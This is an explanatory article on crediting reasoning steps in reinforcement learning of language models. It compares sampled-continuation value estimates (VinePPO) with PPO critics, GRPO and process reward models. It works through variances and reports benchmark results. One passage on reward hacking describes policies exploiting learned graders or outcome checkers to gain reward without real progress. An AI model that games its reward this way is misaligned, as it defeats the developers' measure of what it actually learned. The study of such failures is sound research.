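# Monte Carlo rollouts in place of learned process reward models in reinforcement learning of language models

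## Training a language model on checked answers, and the problem of crediting steps

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models first used them to fit models to human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices and supplied the scores. In mathematics and programming, a short script can replace the reward model by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as the newest kind of training that developers apply after pretraining. It produced the long written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

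The check covers only the end of the answer. The reasoning before it may run to thousands of words, and a mark of right or wrong doesn't show which of them helped.

### One problem, one round of training

A language model might be trained on this primary-school problem: "Pens come in packs of 12 at 9 euros a pack, and Ana needs 30 pens. What does she pay?" The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes four answers, sampling each token according to those probabilities, so the answers differ.

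| Answer | Lines | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. / 12 is also 3 × 4. / Shops do not sell half packs, so 3 packs. / 3 × 9 = 27. | 1 |
| B | 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. / Shops do not sell half packs, so 3 packs. / 3 × 9 = 28. | 0 |
| C | 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. / 2.5 × 9 = 22.50. | 0 |
| D | 2 packs give 24 pens, too few; 3 packs give 36. / 3 × 9 = 27. | 1 |

The mark is called the outcome reward, and the program that computes it is the outcome checker. Here the checker is a few lines of code that compare the last number with 27. Training then adjusts the policy's weights so that the tokens of A and D become slightly more probable in the same contexts, and those of B and C slightly less. The next round uses new questions and the updated policy. Real runs are larger. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 answers to each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions.

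A prefix is the question plus everything written so far. A step is a stretch of reasoning treated as one action. Where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convenience. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) splits answers to easy word problems at line breaks. It splits answers to competition problems at punctuation marks, and splits pieces longer than 100 characters again at an equals sign.

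The value of a prefix is the outcome reward to expect, on average, when a stated policy continues from there. With marks of 1 and 0 it is simply the probability of finishing correctly. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad A(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $R$ is the outcome reward, $s_t$ the prefix before the step, $a_t$ the step, and $s_{t+1}$ the prefix with the step added. After the last step the response is complete, so $R$ replaces the value.

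Suppose the policy solves the pen problem half the time. After "30 ÷ 12 = 2.5" the value is still 0.5, since the policy may go on to round up or may multiply 2.5 by 9. The remark that 12 is 3 × 4 leaves it at 0.5. The decision to buy 3 packs raises it to, say, 0.95, since only a slip in arithmetic can now make the answer wrong. The advantages are then 0, 0, +0.45 and +0.05 for the four steps of A, and 0, +0.45 and −0.95 for the three steps of B. They add up to +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, in each case the final mark minus the value of the bare question. This holds for any answer, because the values in between cancel, so crediting steps means dividing a known total among them.

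### The policy gradient

The direction in which training moves the weights is the policy gradient. With single tokens as the actions, the formula that Kazemnejad and colleagues give for it amounts to

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(s_t,a_t)\,u_t\Big],\qquad u_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those weights, $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled answers. The vector $u_t$ is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$. The advantage multiplies $u_t$, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

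The formula follows from the aim of maximising the expected outcome reward. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla\log p$, and this identity turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, hence the sum over $t$. At this stage the multiplier is still the final mark $R$, the same for every token. Subtracting from it any number $b(s_t)$ that depends only on the prefix leaves the expected gradient as it was, since

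$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Such a number is a baseline. When the baseline is the value of the prefix, the multiplier equals the advantage on average. Training on the raw reward therefore gives the same average update as training on the true advantage, and the two differ only in noise. Lambert notes that the noise is worst when rewards are sparse and each sample scores either 0 or 1.

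### One mark for a whole answer

The way to estimate the advantage that takes the least compute is to compare an answer's mark with the marks of other answers to the same question. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the group's average mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the pen example both are 0.5, so every token of A and D receives +1 and every token of B and C receives −1. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out, named after the oldest policy-gradient algorithm) subtracts the average of the other answers only. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO to language models. In the pen example, RLOO gives each token of A a credit of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each token of B −2/3. Leaving an answer's own mark out of its baseline keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. GRPO includes that mark, and its division by the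 standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions for which nearly all the sampled answers were right or nearly all were wrong.

The result is crude at the level of steps. The unnecessary remark about 3 × 4 gets the same +1 as the decision to round up. In answer B, that decision gets −1 because of a multiplication error one line later. The opening division appears word for word in three of the four answers and gets +1, −1 and −1.

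Giving every token in an answer the same credit is correct on average. Over enough samples, an idle remark appears in good and bad answers alike, and the updates that make it more or less likely cancel out. But a run draws 8 or 64 answers to a question, which is far too few for them to cancel completely. The problem is worse for long answers. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), reports that answers run to about 500 tokens on grade-school problems, while DeepSeek-R1 averages some 23,000 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Most of those tokens probably deserve almost no credit. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the advantages of steps on a subset of competition problems, they found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

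Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segment Policy Optimization* that a policy trained this way gets no reward for partial progress in a failed answer and no penalty for padding in a successful one. They also saw GRPO overfit on grade-school problems. Training accuracy rose while the answers became less varied and validation accuracy levelled off early, though this pattern could have causes other than coarse credit.

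Ahmadian and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that because only complete answers receive a reward, the whole answer can be treated as a single action, without modelling partial answers. In their experiments, plain REINFORCE beat PPO, which assigns credit to each token, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. However, they trained on human preferences, using summaries and chat replies rather than long derivations. PPO is also only one way of estimating token credit, and it may have lost because its estimates were poor.

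### Three ways to tell the steps apart

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of every prefix. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and training fits its predictions to the marks that the answers received. PPO also limits each update by setting a token's gradient to zero once the token's probability has moved a set fraction (20% in the runs of Kazemnejad and colleagues) in the direction its advantage favours. GRPO uses the same limit but has no critic.

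The critic's output serves as a baseline rather than a reward, and the training objective remains the outcome reward. However, some settings of PPO use the critic's prediction for the next prefix in place of the final mark, so the update favours steps that lead to prefixes the critic over-rates. Ahmadian and colleagues describe this as a risk of optimising for biased rewards. Retraining the critic on fresh marks helps correct such errors, and Kazemnejad and colleagues used a setting that replaces the prediction with the real final mark.

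A process reward model (PRM) changes the objective itself. Developers train a network on steps that people or an automatic procedure have labelled, and its score for each step becomes reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, put the two kinds of reward side by side. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with $K$ steps, they are

$$J_{\text{outcome}}=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right],\qquad J_{\text{process}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(x,y_{\le\tau_k})\right],$$

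where $R_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $y_{\le\tau_k}$ the answer up to the end of that step. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. This beat a single score per answer in a test on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, although a trained reward model supplied the scores in both arms, so the test compares fine credit with coarse credit and not a learned grader with a check. In practice, as Guo and colleagues observe, developers usually add the final mark to the step scores. Even then, an answer can gain reward through its step scores without being more often right.

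The remaining way to estimate the value of a partial answer is to stop at the end of a step, let the policy finish the answer several times, and take the share of finishes that are correct. Each finish is called a rollout. Kazemnejad and colleagues use the rollouts only to compute advantages, and they update the policy on the original answers.

| Method | Learned besides the policy | Credit | What training maximises |
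|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, RLOO | Nothing | Same for every token of an answer | Outcome reward |
| PPO | Critic | Differs by token, from predicted values | Outcome reward |
| Process reward model | Step grader | Differs by step, from the grader's scores | Step scores, usually plus outcome reward |
| Sampled continuations | Nothing | Differs by step, from counted successes | Outcome reward |

Developers can also combine sampling with a step grader by sampling continuations to label steps and then training a network on the labels. Lambert still counts this network as a process reward model. The distinction matters because the policy then trains against the network's output rather than fresh samples.

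### Restarting from the middle of an answer

Sampling continuations from an intermediate point requires a way to return to that point, which most reinforcement learning settings lack. A robot that has dropped a cup, for example, cannot return to the moment before. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a standard software interface for such experiments, allows resets only to the starting state. In text generation, the state is just the prefix, and adding a given token always produces the same new prefix. Given the question and the first two lines of answer B as a prompt, the policy continues from "so 3 packs" as it would if it had just generated those words. Most of its continuations will reach 27, which shows that the error is in the last line of B.

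Re-feeding a prefix does not restore the model's state exactly. The model does the same sums in a different order when it reads a prefix than when it generates one, so rounding slightly changes the next-token probabilities. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect at tokens where the model's top two options were close, using four continuations for each option. Re-feeding the text changed the sign of a token's estimated credit in 34% of cases, mostly to or from zero, compared with 15% when the same computation ran twice from the saved internal state. The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so they should have little effect on training that averages over many steps, but the estimate for any single token is unreliable. Software that fixes the order of the sums removed the discrepancy.

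A stricter limit applies to agents, which are models that act on websites, files or other programs. Zhang stresses that feeding the transcript back to the model does not restore the outside world, so a deleted file stays deleted. Text-only reasoning does not have this problem.

Reward hacking means gaining reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. With a learned grader, it takes the form of over-optimisation, in which the grader's score keeps rising while true performance stalls or falls. Pan and colleagues trace this to the policy shifting during training towards texts unlike any in the grader's training data, where the grader has to extrapolate. A process reward model is a learned grader, so it has this weakness. Sampled continuations give credit to steps without a learned grader, but an outcome checker still scores the final answer of every rollout. Does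 sampling therefore avoid over-optimisation, or does it only shift the exploitation to the outcome checker?

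## Estimating the value of a step by sampling continuations

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) replaces PPO's critic with counts of successful rollouts. It leaves the rest of PPO unchanged, including the settings, so a difference in results should come from the value estimates.

### One round of VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues used the following procedure and numbers in their main runs.

1. The current policy writes 8 answers to each of 64 questions. The outcome checker gives each of the 512 answers a mark of 1 or 0.
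2. A script splits each answer into steps. An answer of four steps has four prefixes to examine: the bare question, and the question followed by one, two or three steps.
3. From each prefix the policy writes K new continuations, independently of one another, to the end of the answer. K is 9 by default.
4. The checker marks the continuations. Their average mark becomes the estimated value of the prefix.
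5. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. After the last step, the training answer's own mark takes the place of an estimate.
6. Every token of a step receives that step's advantage.
7. PPO updates the policy on the 512 training answers, and the next round starts with the new weights.

In symbols, with a hat for an estimate and $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ for the continuations from prefix $s$,

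$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

The value of a prefix depends on which policy continues from it. A count of successful continuations from an earlier round estimates the value under the old policy, so the software loads the new weights and samples again each round.

Kazemnejad and colleagues do not train on the continuations because they have no step-by-step credit for them. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do, in *ForkGRPO*. They sample eight continuations from each of three points in an answer and use the averages to credit the stretches between those points. They then also train on the continuations, favouring those that beat the others from the same point. Their diffusion language model starts from blanked-out text and fills it in, but during training they make it write from left to right, so the estimator is the same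 as VinePPO's.

### A worked example

For example, an answer to the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 40?" might reach the correct total, 820, in four steps. With K = 9, the policy writes 36 continuations, nine from each prefix. The results might be as follows.

| Step | Correct before the step | Correct after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "We need 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 40." | 3/9 | 3/9 | 0 |
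| 2. "Pair the ends: 1 + 40, 2 + 39 and so on. Each pair makes 41." | 3/9 | 7/9 | 4/9 |
| 3. "There are 20 pairs." | 7/9 | 7/9 | 0 |
| 4. "20 × 41 = 820." | 7/9 | 1 (the answer's own mark) | 2/9 |

Restating the question receives no credit. The idea of pairing receives most of the credit, because continuations usually succeed with that idea and usually fail without it. The final multiplication receives 2/9, because two of the nine continuations that started just before it were wrong.

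The advantages sum to 6/9, which is the mark of 1 minus the estimated value of 3/9 for the bare question. The estimates in between cancel, so their errors don't affect the sum. If the last line had read "20 × 41 = 840", the last step would have received −7/9 and the pairing step would still have received 4/9.

### The vine procedure of 2015

VinePPO takes its name from a procedure that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. The paper describes two ways to gather data for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update may move the policy. The "single path" method runs the policy from start to finish and credits each action with the rewards that followed it. The "vine" method runs some trajectories as a trunk, picks a subset of the states they passed through, tries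 several actions from each state, and runs a short rollout after every action. Earlier researchers had explored such branching mostly for policy iteration, an older family of methods that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

TRPO includes the actions tried on the branches in its training objective, so it learns from them directly, while VinePPO uses the branches only to help estimate the value of steps on the trunk. Schulman and colleagues also used the same sequence of random numbers for all rollouts from a state, so that differences in reward reflect the action more than luck. VinePPO does not do this for its continuations.

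For a given number of estimates, the vine version produces a training objective with much lower variance, but it needs many more simulator calls and a way to reset the system to an arbitrary state. Both versions learned all the simulated swimming, hopping and walking tasks. On seven Atari games, with one run each, the vine version scored higher on two (7,732 against 1,974 on Q\*bert, for example), lower on four and the same on Pong.

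Returning a language model to an earlier state takes only the text of the prefix, but resetting is still laborious outside language. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method that branches from visited states, has to save a simulated robot's joint positions, velocities, simulation time and several auxiliary quantities before it can return to a state.

### How large the error is

Each continuation is in effect a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability $p$, the true value of the prefix. The variance of one toss is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. Independent variances add, and dividing a sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average of K tosses has variance

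$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat V(s)\big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

| Continuations (K) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 to get a reference value for testing other estimates, which would be far too many for every step of every training answer. The row for K = 1 also describes the signal PPO uses to train its critic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points out that the final mark of a training answer is a one-rollout estimate of the value of any of its prefixes.

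Guo and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marks keep the noise manageable, since the variance of each mark, $p(1-p)$, can't exceed 0.25, and they found 4 or 9 continuations enough for training. Nine is still too few to measure the value of a single prefix precisely. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average over $K$ continuations. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the error is no larger than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2K)}$. At 95% confidence, nine continuations guarantee only an error of at most about 0.45, and guaranteeing 0.1 takes 185 continuations.

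An advantage is a difference between two estimates, and it collects the error of both. If $p$ is the value before the step and $q$ the value after it, and the two sets of continuations are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat A\big]=\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{K}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2K}.$$

For the last step, the mark is known exactly, so only the term with $p$ remains. Jia and colleagues prove the same two limits, with the limit for the last step half as large as the limit for the other steps. Substituting the example's observed shares for the unknown $p$ and $q$ gives the following.

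| Step | Estimated advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The pairing step stands out by about two standard errors, which is only suggestive. Suppose a step changes nothing and the true value is 0.5 before and after it. Two sets of nine continuations, one from each side of the step, will differ by four or more successes about one time in ten and will have the same number of successes less than one time in five. Most such steps therefore receive some credit or blame by chance.

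Errors in neighbouring steps also tend to have opposite signs, because the steps share an estimate. If the 7/9 between steps 2 and 3 is too high by 0.15, step 2 gets 0.15 too much and step 3 gets 0.15 too little. Kazemnejad and colleagues print an answer that may show this, in which the task is to write a sum as a single fraction. Replacing 2·7 by 14 gets −0.3, and adding the numerators in the next step gets +0.4, although neither step is a mistake or an insight. A single estimate between the two steps that was too low by chance would produce this pattern, though Kazemnejad and colleagues take the steps to have affected the chance of success.

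### Why noisy estimates can still train a model

Noise of 0.2 seems large enough to hide the effect of most steps, which barely change the value. Their effect is small partly because the policy often gives one next token a probability close to 1. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, proves that a token's advantage can't exceed $1-\pi(a\mid s)$ in size, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the token's probability. The value before a token is an average over everything the policy might write next. If the policy writes one token 98% of the time, continuations from that token already make up 98% of the average, so writing it can change the value by at most 0.02. Even when the probability is spread more evenly, the policy may only be choosing between two wordings that lead to the same result.

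Training works despite the noise because each update uses many estimates. The errors average zero, so over many answers they mostly cancel, while a real effect adds up. Suppose that a habit such as checking the units raises the value by 0.05 and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. One occurrence is almost no evidence of the effect, but the average over a hundred has a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to show it. A single round contains 512 answers, which at ten steps each would give about 5,000 estimates. They combine in this way only when the steps are similar enough for the same change in the weights to affect them all.

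The noise is also often smaller than the worst case. It shrinks to zero as the value approaches 0 or 1, where a policy that is bound to fail or succeed gets the same mark on all nine continuations. Many prefixes seem to have values near these extremes. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference value 70% to 90% of the time. Nine continuations can't give an estimate that close when the value is 0.5, since the nearest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, are each 0.056 away. Most of the prefixes they tested must therefore have been close to certain success or failure.

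The alternative, which gives every token the mark minus the average for the question, is noisy as well. If the counts in the example are taken as the true values, this method credits all four steps with 2/3, and its root-mean-square error against the true advantages is 0.53. Sampling nine continuations per prefix reduces the error to 0.19. An even split of the total, which gives each step 1/6, has an error of 0.18, and sampling needs more than ten continuations per prefix to beat it. But an even split always gives the pairing step too little credit, and more data doesn't correct that. Jia and colleagues prove that a single number for a whole answer retains an error as long as the steps differ in value, whereas the mean squared error of sampled differences is at most proportional to 1/K. They add that more accurate step values don't guarantee better training. In the one comparison that Kazemnejad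 and colleagues ran, with K at 1, 3 and 9, accuracy rose with K, though even the small values worked well.

Questions that the policy almost never solves are harder to learn from. If the value of a prefix is 0.01, nine continuations all fail 91% of the time, and a step that doubles the chance of success usually leaves no trace. Li works out the cost for a chain of choices in which any wrong turn is fatal. When the policy chooses correctly with probability $p$ and then succeeds with a small probability $P$, the number of rollouts needed before the signal equals the noise is about

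$$n\approx\frac{1}{(1-p)^2\,P}.$$

If the policy makes the right choice half the time and then has a 1% chance of success, this takes 400 rollouts. Branching from the middle of the answer doesn't avoid the need for so many, because each branch still has to get through all the remaining steps.

Jia and colleagues deal with noise by shrinking small differences. They multiply each estimated advantage $\hat A$ by $\hat A^2/(\hat A^2+u)$, where $u$ is the largest variance the estimate could have. With marks of 0 and 1 and nine continuations, a difference of 4/9 (0.44) between two neighbouring estimates shrinks to 0.35, and a difference of 1/9 (0.11) shrinks to 0.02. This removes most accidental credit but also most small real effects, and the advantages no longer sum to the mark minus the starting value.

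### Why the gradient is unbiased for any K

Without shrinking, the number of continuations affects only the noise. The policy gradient multiplies each direction $u_t$ by the true advantage, and VinePPO puts the estimate in its place. Hold the prefix and the step fixed, and average over all the continuations that the policy might have written:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(s_t,a_t)\mid s_t,a_t\big]=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=A(s_t,a_t).$$

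The average of $\hat A\,u_t$ is therefore $A\,u_t$ for any K, even K = 1. Suppose a step raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9, and we sample one continuation from before the step and one from after it. The estimated advantage is +1 with probability 0.45, −1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. These estimates average exactly 0.4, the true advantage, although no single estimate is close to it.

The estimate of the value after the step must be correct on average, and it is, because the current policy generates the continuations. The estimate of the value before the step is only a baseline, and its continuations start from the earlier prefix and don't involve the step, so it could be quite wrong without harm.

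Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that the policy gradient stays unbiased when each action is weighted by an unbiased estimate of the reward that follows it, minus anything fixed before the action, as in VinePPO. They consider bias worse than noise because more samples reduce noise, whereas training with a biased gradient can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

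Giving every token in a step the same advantage also fits the rule, because this is equivalent to the ordinary policy gradient with steps as the actions.

The estimate is unbiased for the average score this checker gives when this policy continues from the step. Zhang stresses that changing the continuing policy, length limit or checker changes the quantity being estimated. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the estimate counts it as a success.

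### What changes in practice

The argument applies only to the first update, when the policy is still the one that wrote the answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues go through the 512 answers twice in batches of 64, making 16 updates, and the policy has already changed by the second. PPO corrects for this, within its 20% limit, by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

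PPO's clipping limit can bias updates even when the advantage estimates are unbiased. Suppose a token's true advantage is zero, but its probability has risen by 25% since the policy wrote the answer, which puts it past the limit. Estimates of +0.2 and −0.2 are equally likely, but PPO ignores the positive ones and acts on the negative ones, so the token becomes less probable on average. This doesn't happen in the first update after sampling, because no probabilities have changed yet.

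Kazemnejad and colleagues also rescale the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all the advantages equally, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. But the standard deviation is computed from the same noisy estimates, which makes the result slightly biased. The size of the update also comes to depend on K. With a smaller K, the estimates are noisier and their standard deviation is larger, so dividing by it shrinks the real differences more.

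The choice of step boundaries can introduce bias too. The proof assumes that each boundary depends only on the text before it, as a line break does. Jia and colleagues choose their branching points after the whole answer has been generated, at the position in each stretch where the policy was least certain of the next token. The estimated differences are still correct on average, but Jia and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't establish that the policy gradient is unbiased. VinePPO's rule for competition problems also depends slightly on later text, since whether it splits a piece of text at an equals sign depends on the length of the whole piece. The effect is probably small, and nobody appears to have measured it.

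## Sampled values compared with a learned critic

A critic's predictions, unlike a process reward model's scores, are not part of the reward, but errors in them can still assign credit to the wrong tokens. The case for VinePPO depends on how large those errors are.

### How a critic's errors reach the gradient

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced in 2015. Let $\hat V_t$ be the critic's prediction for the prefix before token $t$. Each token changes the prediction by $\delta_t=\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t$, and for the last token, $T$, the final mark takes the place of the next prediction, so $\delta_T=R-\hat V_T$. GAE credits a token with its own change plus all the later ones, each weighted by a further factor of $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1. Collecting the terms gives

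$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l}=-\hat V_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\hat V_{t+l}+\lambda^{T-t}R.$$

The first term on the right is a baseline, so its errors cancel on average. Errors in the middle term don't cancel, because its predictions come after the token. If a phrase leads to prefixes whose value the critic overestimates, the phrase gets undeserved credit, and sampling more answers doesn't correct this. At λ = 1 the middle term vanishes and the estimate is $R-\hat V_t$, which is unbiased whatever the critic predicts. At λ = 0 the mark enters only the last token's estimate.

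The sum of the numbers from 1 to 40 illustrates the difference. If the earlier counts are the true values, the chance of success is 3/9 before each of the first two steps and 7/9 before each of the last two. The final answer is correct. The example treats each step as one action and compares an exact critic with a faulty one that overestimates the value of the prefix after step 1 by 2/9.

| Step | λ = 0, exact | λ = 0, faulty | λ = 1, exact | λ = 1, faulty |
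|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the question | 0 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 6/9 |
| 2. Pair the ends | 4/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 4/9 |
| 3. Count the pairs | 0 | 0 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 4. Multiply | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

With λ = 0, the faulty critic gives the restatement as much credit as the key idea, and it will do so in every answer that opens this way. With λ = 1, the critic's error lowers the second step's credit by 2/9, but it would lower the credit for anything the policy wrote there by the same amount, so the policy learns no false preference. However, credit is noisier with λ = 1. Even with an exact critic, the restatement gets 6/9 in this answer and −3/9 in answers that fail, and its average comes to zero only over many answers.

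### VinePPO against PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues first posted their experiments in 2024 and presented them at ICML in 2025. They trained RhoMath, with 1.1 billion weights, and DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They first fine-tuned each model on the solutions in the training set. Every method then trained on 64 answers per question over the whole run, with a reward of 1 or 0. VinePPO's continuations did not count towards the 64, so it generated far more text than the other methods.

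PPO and VinePPO both used the settings that worked best for PPO in a search on the small model. GRPO and RLOO started from the same settings, with some extra tuning for stability. Two other methods don't use reinforcement learning. RestEM repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, and DPO+ trains on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

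| Method | RhoMath, GSM8K | RhoMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RestEM | 42.8 | 17.3 | 72.0 | 34.9 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| DPO+ | 46.4 | 19.2 | 74.4 | 37.6 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

VinePPO scored highest in all four columns, and for each model its lead over PPO was larger on the harder problems. PPO beat GRPO in every column, though by only 0.3 points in one. Each score is an average over 16 rounds of sampling, which reduces random variation in the test answers but not differences between training runs.

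Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gap between PPO and VinePPO to the accuracy of the value estimates. But the two methods also compute the advantage differently. PPO ran at λ = 1, so it credited each token with the final reward minus the critic's prediction. VinePPO credits each step with the change in estimated value, and uses the final reward only for the last step. If the true value is 0.5 both before and after a step, PPO's estimate has a standard error of 0.5 even with an exact critic, because the final reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. VinePPO's estimate, with nine continuations sampled before the step and nine after, has a standard error of 0.24. VinePPO would therefore probably have kept some of its lead against a perfect critic.

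The results for smaller K, all from RhoMath, are harder to explain.

| | PPO | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| MATH | 18.1 | 19.9 | 21.2 | 23.0 |

With K = 1, each credit is the difference between two single samples, each either 0 or 1, so its standard error can be as high as 0.71. That is a larger error than PPO has with a good critic, yet VinePPO did at least as well as PPO on both datasets. One possible reason is that PPO's noise has the same sign throughout an answer, since all the tokens share one reward, whereas VinePPO's errors vary from step to step and partly cancel. VinePPO also gives exactly zero credit to a step when the continuations sampled before and after it have the same outcome, while a critic's small errors leave some credit on nearly every token. The 1.8-point gap on MATH could also be due to chance.

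Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting model using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. At the same divergence, VinePPO had the higher test accuracy with both models and on both datasets. They favour the explanation that steps with zero advantage drop out of the update, so training doesn't change the policy's behaviour at those steps.

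VinePPO also had the highest test accuracy for a given accuracy on the training questions. RestEM did worst on this measure and was overfitting towards the end of training. The measure matters because hard questions with checkable answers are scarce, and the policy learns nothing more from a question it always solves.

PPO was also less robust to higher sampling temperatures, which make the answers more varied. Kazemnejad and colleagues repeated the first third of the larger model's training on MATH at these temperatures. VinePPO learned faster as the temperature rose, but PPO did not, and its training diverged at the highest temperature, 1.0.

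### Time and memory

Sampling continuations makes each VinePPO iteration slower than a PPO iteration, nearly 5 times slower for the small model on MATH and nearly 2 times slower for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed far fewer iterations.

| MATH | RhoMath, 4 A100 chips | DeepSeekMath, 8 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per iteration | 80 | 312 |
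| VinePPO, seconds per iteration | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in iterations to reach PPO's best | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time to reach PPO's best | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

For the large model, VinePPO needs 2.8 times fewer iterations and each takes 1.87 times as long, which is consistent with the reported 1.5-times speedup. For the small model, nine times fewer iterations at 4.75 times the length would give a 1.9-times speedup, which doesn't match the reported one. Either the early iterations were much quicker than the average or one of the published figures is wrong. These speedups apply only to reaching PPO's best score, and a full VinePPO run on MATH takes longer than a full PPO run.

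On MATH, the small model improved faster in wall-clock time with K = 9 continuations than with 1 or 3, even though each iteration took longer. Answers on GSM8K are so short that the large model's iterations were faster with VinePPO than with PPO, and VinePPO reached PPO's best result 2.2 times faster.

PPO's critic and its optimiser take up 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-weight model. VinePPO avoids this memory use because it has no critic.

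### What the critic had learned

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the predictions of PPO's critics with reference values from 256 continuations per prefix. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the predictions were less accurate than the critics' explained variance suggested. Explained variance, the usual test of a critic, is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for, and for PPO's critics it was between 0.7 and 0.9.

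The critic's predictions were rarely within 0.05 of the reference value early in training, but 65% of them were by late in training. Of the estimates based on nine sampled continuations, 70% to 90% were that close throughout training. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always succeeded.

Another test required less precision. The policy generated five possible next steps from the same prefix, and the critic had to give its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed close to 20% for most of the run and improved only slightly, whereas the highest sampled value usually belonged to the correct step.

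A critic can pass the first test and fail this one because value varies mostly between questions. Suppose half the prefixes belong to easy questions with values around 0.9, half belong to hard ones with values around 0.1, and steps move the value up or down by 0.1. A critic that has learned only which questions are easy would have an explained variance of 0.94, but it would give all five next steps the same score.

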